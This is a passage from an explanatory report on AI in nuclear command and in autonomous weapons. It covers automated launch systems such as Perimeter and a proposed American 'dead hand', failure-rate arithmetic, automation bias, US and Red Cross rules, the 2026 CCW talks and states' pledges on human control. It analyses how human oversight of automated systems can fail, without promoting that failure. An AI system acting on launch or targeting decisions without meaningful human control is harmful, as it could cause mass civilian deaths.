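When a warning seems credible, staff have to explain it to the leader and present the options. AI could help by bringing together information that people would otherwise overlook. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives an example from 1962, when American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads. American intelligence also photographed the ship unloading in Cuba just before the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, so American commanders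 had been planning to bomb and invade the island without this strong evidence that it held nuclear weapons.

Word choice alone could cause a failure at this stage. Depp and Scharre imagine software that detects signs of a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it adds a conclusion the evidence may not support, since the missile's owner might be conducting an exercise.

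Lin thinks using AI to choose targets is safer in advance, when planners have time to check its suggestions, than during an attack. He also thinks AI is better suited to problems with measurable answers, such as finding the best route for a cruise missile, than to judging intentions or recommending a course of action. Most analysts would accept AI that organises information but are much more wary of AI that recommends a nuclear response.

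### Authorization and the Soviet Perimeter system

Analysts come closest to agreement on authorization, where most would rule out AI altogether. The nearest precedent for automating it is Perimeter, sometimes called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an American attack killed its leaders. Accounts by Depp and Scharre and the National Security Archive suggest that it works in five steps:

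1. Someone activates the system, which is not meant to run all the time.
2. A network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack.
3. If it finds them, the system waits for a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker.
5. The bunker's crew can then launch special rockets that transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

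Depp and Scharre explain that the system was supposed to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on a doubtful warning. Leaders who knew that retaliation was guaranteed could wait for better evidence. The danger is that faulty sensors could coincide with a communications failure, leaving an officer with launch authority and no way to reach anyone who knew what had happened.

Some accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic once activated, while in others the officers in the bunker make the final decision. Russian officials called it combat-ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved, but did not disclose how. There is no public confirmation that it uses AI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the original system as following fixed rules, which makes that system a precedent for automation more than for machine learning.

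### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, mainly because a president could have too little time to respond to an attack. A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president at most six minutes to decide.

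"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" discussed four options for the United States. It could build forces able to survive a first strike, prepare to strike first on intelligence of an imminent attack, or put its rivals under the same time pressure it faced so that they would negotiate. The fourth option was a system in which the president chose responses in advance and AI detected an attack, selected the matching response and directed the forces to carry it out.

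They developed the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, the president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the response chosen for that attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, it would authorise that response by itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment before it moved forward, and people would step in if the results differed.

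O'Brien disputes that warning times are shrinking. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile over a long route, so it may give a president more time. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, and Russia's Poseidon torpedo cannot reach inland command posts. Even if warning times did shrink, he thinks automation would be a poor remedy, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors once the war began. Unlike a program that plays Go, which always has the correct positions of the pieces, a program in a nuclear crisis would have no guarantee that its data was accurate.

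Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce false alarms only if their errors were independent. If they all received the data from the simulated attack of 1979, they could all classify it as real. Requiring agreement would also increase missed attacks. If three algorithms each detected 99% of attacks and their errors were independent, all three would detect the same attack only 97% of the time.

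If automatic mode had the false-alarm rate from the earlier example, one in 10,000 per day, and a president left it on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.3%. That is 30,000 times the yearly limit of one in 10 million that Saltini and Pan suggested as an example.

Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 other Britons about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. They told some participants that an automated system would carry out the threat and told the others that people would.

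Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. Participants were told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince a sceptical rival that it did. The survey also tested a threat in support of an invasion, while Lowther and McGiffin had retaliation in mind.

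A threat of automated launch is more believable because people cannot easily stop the launch, but that also removes their chance to catch a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states should reject automated launch despite its possible advantages. Like Depp and Scharre, they recommend protecting the forces a state would use to retaliate. O'Brien's alternatives include mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

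Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would have to make the decision without practice. This is the strongest part of their case, but it does not require automatic launch. A president could study the scenarios and rehearse the choices, yet leave the final decision until an attack had been confirmed.

### Transmission and delivery

After a leader authorises an attack, the order has to reach the forces. AI could help find a working communications route or detect an intruder in the network. The AI could fail by blocking a genuine order or by treating an attack on the network as normal traffic. Hruby and Miller rate this use as low risk, which is reasonable as long as the AI never creates or alters an order and existing codes are still required to authenticate each one.

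In nuclear delivery systems, AI could predict when a missile part will fail or plan a bomber's route before a conflict. Analysts generally accept these uses because people have time to check the results. Giving an uncrewed vehicle control of a nuclear weapon is much more controversial. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can return, such as robotic bombers. They argue that a drone, unlike a missile, could be sent out on patrol before anyone had decided to attack, leaving its nuclear weapon dependent on a radio link and software. They cite a small US Army drone that lost contact over southern Arizona in 2017 and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

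| Stage | What AI could do | What a failure could look like | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Filter out false missile tracks | Discards a real missile or passes on a false one | Acceptable if officers can check it |
| Warning assessment | Compare satellites, radars and intelligence | Presents a false attack as confirmed | Conditional on independent evidence |
| Decision support | Summarise information and prepare options | Misstates a rival's intentions or leaves out doubts | Conditional; advice to launch is widely opposed |
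| Authorization | Match an attack to a response chosen in advance | Starts a nuclear war after a false alarm | Ruled out by most analysts |
| Transmission | Reroute messages and detect intruders | Blocks or corrupts a genuine order | Acceptable if it cannot issue orders |
| Delivery | Plan routes and maintenance; control uncrewed vehicles | A missed fault, or a nuclear weapon out of control | Planning acceptable; autonomous nuclear weapons widely opposed |

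### Why a person at the launch decision is not enough

Lin imagines a chain of command in which software processes the sensor data, assesses the attack and sends the national leader a confident recommendation, with no people in between. The leader would still make the decision, so the state could claim to have kept a human in the loop. But the leader would know only what the software reported, and automation bias would make its recommendation harder to question.

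Such a leader might also be told, accurately, that the system detects attacks with 99% reliability and conclude that an attack is 99% certain, when the true chance in the calm example is 1%. A useful report would state what each sensor had detected, which sensors had not confirmed the alert, and how often similar alerts had been false.

The officers in 1980 could reject the alarm because they had separate evidence and could telephone one another. That check is weaker if AI prepares the warning, the intelligence summary and the list of options. Saltini and Pan warn that errors can spread undetected even with a person in the loop. Singer (2026) similarly argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic dangers.

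People need to be involved at earlier stages too, with enough time and information to disagree. Depp and Scharre doubt that someone who passively watches a machine for hours can suddenly spot an error and take over. They want the US Defense Department to specify whether a person must analyse the data or may just pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president.

### Proposals for safer use

Lin offers five principles for deciding where AI belongs in a country's nuclear forces:

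- **People remain the most important part of nuclear command.** Their role should be meaningful, which a promise to keep someone in the loop does not guarantee.
- **The risk of AI depends on the rest of a country's nuclear posture.** A false alarm is more dangerous if the country plans to launch vulnerable missiles before an attack can destroy them.
- **Agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely to succeed.** Inspectors could not easily tell what a computer program was for.
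- **Countries can reduce the risks of their own AI.** They do not need a rival's consent to avoid a dangerous use.
- **AI can sometimes strengthen human control.** It could flag warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons for others to review, or help confirm the identity of someone entering a secure area.

For the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, companies already use something similar, people have time to review the output, engineers can check it against known facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and there is a way to limit the harm if the AI fails. He does not combine them into a score, because they measure different things.

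Software that predicts when a truck at a missile base needs repair could meet all six conditions. A warning classifier fails the first because a mistake could contribute to war, and it may fail the third because officers have only minutes to review its output. It partly meets the fourth, because engineers can check whether it recognises a missile but not whether it recognises an attack. Its designers have the most influence over whether it meets the fifth. If officers can still read the satellite and radar data directly, they can switch the classifier off and keep working.

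Depp and Scharre oppose dead hands, but they think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, provided that designers combine a machine's speed with human judgement. They ask whether the United States should require two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, just as it requires confirmation from two types of sensor. This would protect against some software flaws, but the two systems would also need independent sources of data.

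Scharre and Depp reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress towards agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control. Intelligence software built for conventional war can still influence a nuclear decision, so the Pentagon's priorities do not remove the risk.

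In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. She argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She adds that AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

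A country can review its own systems without letting a rival inspect them, so these reviews avoid the verification problem that Lin describes. But outsiders may never learn whether the government acted on the findings. Reviewers would need access to the conventional intelligence software that informs nuclear decisions and enough independence to criticise the people who run it.

Reviewers could find weaknesses in a warning system without predicting every fault. Before the false alarms of June 1980, a reviewer could not have known which chip would fail, but could have noticed that NORAD's test messages looked like attack reports and that its staff could not see what they were sending. NORAD changed the message format and added a display afterward.

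## Rules for conventional autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but armed forces must obey international humanitarian law when they use them, as with any weapon. Some governments add rules of their own. The best-known national policy, the American Directive 3000.09, sorts autonomous weapons mainly by role and by whether a person supervises them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would sort them by how predictable they are and what they attack. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text that is vaguer than the directive or the ICRC's proposal and relies mostly on existing law.

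### The American directive

The current version, from January 2023, does not ban any class of weapon. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it sends some weapons to senior officials for approval. A new weapon goes through six steps:

1. **Classification.** Officials decide whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. One autonomous mode is enough to make it an autonomous weapon.
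2. **Exemption.** They check whether its role excuses it from senior review.
3. **First review.** Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. It must keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. The reviewers also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
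4. **Testing.** Engineers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures.
5. **Second review.** Before the weapon enters service, senior officials examine the test results, the training and the operators' instructions. Lawyers review it again.
6. **Changes.** When engineers alter the software, they repeat earlier tests to make sure that the safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can require a new senior review.

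Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle, provided they select objects and not people as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, with the same limit on targets;
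- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some radio jammers.

Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for other weapons too, but not the legal review.

Under these rules, a ship's gun in automatic mode needs no senior review, while a loitering munition that seeks out vehicles to attack needs two reviews. An air-defence battery is exempt from senior review if a crew supervises it and it is defending a base against a missile attack. Patriot had much the same role when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption therefore covers a use that has led to fatal errors before, and the directive relies on ordinary testing to prevent them.

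The directive uses some of the criteria that matter for risk. Designers must match a weapon's safeguards to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the directive's limits on time and area address controllability. But it sets no maximum failure rate, and its review criteria do not include how a rival would interpret a mistake. The White House's deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026, apparently without a public revision.

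### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed a two-tier treaty since 2021. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit any that people design or use to attack human beings. The second tier would allow other autonomous weapons within limits:

- **Target:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.
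- **Place:** only situations without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Duration and scale:** a limited time, area and number of attacks, so that a person can make a judgement about each specific attack.
- **Supervision:** a person who can monitor the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The limit on targets depends on whether an object is a lawful target because of its nature, or because of its location, purpose or use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. A tank is a lawful target by nature, so its status is much less likely to change while a munition searches for it.

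The paper gives three reasons for banning weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire such weapons.

The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same phrase the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses to define a mine. The parallel is apt because a person who lays a mine, like a person who deploys one of these weapons, does not know who will set it off.

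The ICRC's proposal would permit a ship's gun to fire at missiles and a loitering munition to attack tanks in an empty desert, but not in a town. A commander might reasonably object that this rules out some attacks that would be lawful and accurate. For example, a civilian-model truck carrying enemy ammunition may be a lawful target, but under the proposal a person would have to choose it.

### Whether a machine may select people as targets

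Software that reliably recognised surrender could weaken the ICRC's first reason by reducing the risk of attacking people who are giving up. A second argument, based on human dignity, does not depend on accuracy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He argued that a soldier about to shoot someone can recognise a fellow human being and hold fire, whereas software matches sensor data to a profile and no person considers whether this particular individual should die. On this view, anyone who uses such a weapon wrongs the person it kills, even if that person is a lawful target.

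The argument applies to every tactical role. The moral objection is to how the victim was chosen, so it applies equally to an automatic gun that kills one soldier at a remote outpost and to a swarm that kills hundreds.

One reply is that accuracy matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers carrying out 200 attacks would kill 10 civilians by mistake and machines would kill four. A ban would then result in six more civilian deaths, and the civilians at risk might well prefer the machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than people, partly because they do not shoot out of fear or anger. At a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, industry speakers made a similar case for precision, while technical experts warned of failures and bias. In resolution 80/57, the UN General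 Assembly accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

People who object on grounds of dignity can accept that autonomous weapons would save lives and still oppose them, just as many people oppose torture even if it would save lives. They have more trouble explaining why existing weapons are different. A gunner who shells a trench never sees the people inside or considers them individually. A supporter of the ban can answer that the gunner's commander chose that trench at that moment, whereas a commander who sends a munition to search for people leaves open who will die and where.

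The other main reply is military need. A small unit may face a mass infantry assault while its radio links are jammed, and the defenders could die waiting for a person to approve each shot. Governments have weighed such needs before, as when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. But when attackers come on foot, a crew present at the gun usually has enough time to approve firing.

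The dignity argument rests on a moral premise that test results cannot prove or refute. It also does not cover everyone a machine might kill, because the ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks with crews inside. Even those who reject the argument have a practical reason to require human approval for attacks on people, because surrender and injury are hard to detect with sensors.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

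The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains "elements of an instrument" but leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without intervention by a human operator, identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in the EJIL: Talk! article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

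Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out two understandings, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first is that a system's capability counts, not the purpose it was designed for. A ship's gun built to stop missiles would therefore seem to qualify, since it can also kill the crew of an aircraft.

The second concerns groups of targets. The description covers weapons that are given only a category of target and must determine which objects belong to it, but not weapons used against a specific group that the people planning the attack have identified. It would include a munition programmed to find tanks somewhere in a valley, but not a bomb dropped on a tank column that the crew have identified. This is close to the distinction CNAS draws between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

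Sari finds the description unclear for networks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon can work without. His example is a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new phrase, "operating together", could include much looser combinations, and the parts that identify, check and attack a target may change from one attack to the next. Sensors and software that are not weapons themselves might then need a legal review as parts of a weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase means much the same as the old one.

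A wider description could help, because a faulty label from one part of a network can cause another part to attack the wrong target. But SIPRI pointed out that an earlier draft did not cover software that only advises people on targets, such as the AI that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The final description also requires a weapon that engages targets, so it would probably not cover software that leaves each attack to a person.

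### Human control in the report

The July draft of paragraph 36 had spelled out what control involves. As Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, describes it, the draft called for four things:

- a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses legal duties and ethical considerations;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of attacks;
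- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission;
- a means to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

These measures correspond closely to the criteria for controllability. The ICRC told the group that it must not lose this level of detail.

The final text is weaker. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later. In it, the chair said that the report still requires control and human judgement, describes how people exercise them and includes related measures. Italy added that people can exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly. But Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying them. France said the text still lacked several things, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, details of testing, and reviews of modified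 weapons.

The order of the words may also matter. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegates described the agreed concept as "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether software could supply some of the control.

Governments also disagree about what the wording requires. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. By September 2026, it was praising the group's paragraphs on control as progress in explaining how to comply with that law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these paragraphs create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that a weapon may act autonomously within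 a mission that a person has already authorised.

### What the group removed

The sharpest cuts came in the last week. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, and to ethical considerations. It also narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch does not say which state asked for which cut. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

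The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, required people to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, but it used none of the four technical terms. The group's July 2026 draft included all four, and its September report left them out.

Each term relates to a different way of limiting harm:

- **Predictability** matters most for weapons that nobody can correct in time, such as a munition with one warhead.
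- **Reliability** concerns how often a weapon fails. A treaty that does not mention it gives states no common duty to measure failures, let alone to stay below a limit.
- **Explainability** helps a crew diagnose a fault quickly. It could also help a government persuade a rival that an attack was an accident.
- **Traceability** means keeping records of what the system detected and what people ordered. Investigators need these to assign responsibility and to stop other weapons with the same flaw.

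Design and development matter because engineers have to build some controls, such as an abort link or a self-destruct timer, into a munition before launch. A rule on use could forbid commanders to launch munitions without such controls, but the army may have bought thousands of these munitions by the time that rule applies.

Without ethical considerations, the text is harder to use in an argument about dignity, and its narrower legal scope gives less coverage to police use of autonomous weapons. Existing law still applies despite both cuts. Humanitarian law forbids attacks whose effects people cannot limit as the law requires, so some unpredictable weapons remain unlawful, and human rights law binds police forces.

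Oddly, the United States requires at home some of what Human Rights Watch reports missing from the international text. Directive 3000.09 applies the Defense Department's AI principles, which include reliability and traceability, and it requires testers to assess reliability. The United States may object less to the standards than to letting other states judge whether it meets them.

The three sets of rules would treat conventional weapons differently:

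| Weapon and use | US directive | Red Cross proposal | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun firing at missiles | No senior review if a crew supervises it | Allowed within limits | Probably covered, because the gun can kill |
| Loitering munition hunting tanks | Senior review before development and fielding | Allowed away from civilians, with a way to stop it | Covered if it chooses the tanks itself |
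| Loitering munition hunting people | Senior review, but no ban | Banned | Covered, but with no specific ban |
| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | No senior review for supervised defence against fast or mass attacks | Allowed against military aircraft and missiles, under supervision | Covered, though its boundaries are unclear |

None of the three gives much weight to escalation. The General Assembly's resolution 80/57 mentions concern that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and escalate it, but a treaty based on the experts' report would include no test for these risks. A munition could satisfy every legal rule about its target and still be a bad choice for use near a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

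### The November Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. The talks ran into the early hours of the 21st. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, as Anews reported. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

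Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It also claimed the weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians.

The United States put more emphasis on the need for further work. It wanted a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, subgroups for technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Experts could use the extra time to work on the many details the report leaves open, but voluntary exchanges would not require any state to change a weapon.

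Supporters of a treaty wanted a faster process. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying a Reuters report, says about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon and lists Israel among the opponents. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

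The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. It noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

Such majorities cannot force a decision under the CCW's consensus rule. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the mine treaty. That would allow stricter rules, possibly including a ban on targeting people, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out. Several governments, including South Africa, which wants negotiations, have argued against moving the talks because they fear it would divide the effort. The new mandate keeps the main military powers involved but gives each of them a veto over the result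 in 2028.

### A supplier's own standard

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has tried to apply its own reliability standard. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission for the armed forces to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them and the necessary safeguards did not exist. He did not argue that such weapons are wrong in principle. He said that the company had offered to help the department improve reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

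Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had given Anthropic until the next day to accept the department's terms. He wrote in a post that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a risk to the military supply chain, and the company said it would challenge the decision in court.

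If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about whether to use Claude in such a weapon then than about who should decide when it was safe. The department can argue that elected governments and the officials they appoint should decide, and that it knows the missions and runs the tests. Anthropic can reply that a developer knows its model's weaknesses best, and that the directive sets no failure rate the department would have to meet. But Amodei's statement didn't specify a rate either, so an outsider couldn't tell when a model would count as safe enough.

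A supplier's refusal also applies only to its own products, so a military customer can turn to a competitor. It does not affect the many autonomous weapons that run on simpler software, such as close-in guns.

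## Rules for AI in nuclear command

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the CCW's new mandate concerns weapons that select and attack targets. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people should control nuclear weapons. Their statements cover different stages of NC3, and a government could drop almost any of them without breaking a law.

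### What each state has promised

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise appeared in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises those three, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, sets out this text and several later ones. "Informing" a decision covers warning assessment and decision support, and "executing" it covers transmission. But Su and colleagues found that states have not fully spelled out which actions are critical, so a government could decide that filtering satellite data is not critical and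 automate it completely.

The United States used nearly the same words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and applied them to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. Congress put a narrower version into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision. The word "positive" seems to exclude a system that launches unless somebody stops it. The section is a statement of policy, which Congress can amend. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system.

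In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own account of the meeting. The affirmation covers authorization but not warning, decision support or the transmission of orders. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the two leaders addressed the danger most people think of first, which is a leader handing the decision to a machine.

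Russia had no clear official position when Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025. The commander of its land-based missile forces had called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", but that was an assessment of the technology, not a promise. In May 2026, Russia told the NPT conference that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. It called this approach an "immutable constant".

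India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan has endorsed human control in one document, the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. France, Britain and the United States also endorsed the blueprint.

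| State | Commitment | Stages covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Joint paper, 2022 | Warning to transmission, but only "critical" actions | None |
| United States | Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | A statute that states a policy |
| United States and China | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Authorization | None |
| Pakistan | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Nuclear decision-making in general | None |
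| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | None named | None |
| India | Statement to a UN committee, 2026 | Authorization | None |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear position as of October 2025 | None | None |

The differences in wording matter for a system like the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which a president chooses responses in advance and can switch on an automatic mode. Supporters could argue that it respects the Biden and Xi statement because a human made the decision in advance. They would find it harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, because software in automatic mode would both assess the attack and order the response. The system would also seem to conflict with section 1638, unless missile crews still had to turn their keys.

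Russia's wording raises a similar question about Perimeter. People are involved if the officers in its bunker make the final decision, but those officers take over only when the highest leaders cannot be reached. The leaders' oversight may therefore consist only of having activated the system.

### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The demand covers every stage, so it goes further than any promise by a nuclear-armed state. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear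 use, and to report voluntarily on how they apply those policies. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, so it is unclear whether this request extends to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. A committee had earlier approved the draft, which Mexico proposed, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

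The United States and Russia both affirmed the principle of human control a few months after the vote, so voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing that principle. The American objection to a companion resolution on military AI suggests another motive. The US delegation feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Japan abstained on the committee draft and cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK in TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

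States without nuclear weapons have their own reservations. The United States put the 2022 promise in a draft of its 2023 political declaration on military AI, then removed it while seeking other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that some officials had privately worried that promising human control could make nuclear strikes ordered by humans seem legitimate. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly avoided this problem by describing human control as a measure to apply until states eliminate nuclear weapons. That wording suits supporters of disarmament but may make it harder for nuclear-armed states to vote for the resolution.

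The 2026 NPT conference ended in May without consensus, the third such failure in a row. It left no text that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had accepted, only national reports such as those from Russia and the United States. Kimball says the five states had insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

The General Assembly put AI in NC3 on its provisional agenda for the session that began in September 2026. Around the start of December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, in force since 2021, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under full human control, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. RSIS argues in *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that resolution 80/23 has at least created a platform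 for further discussion. Its value will depend on whether the nuclear-armed states take part.

### Talks between the United States and China

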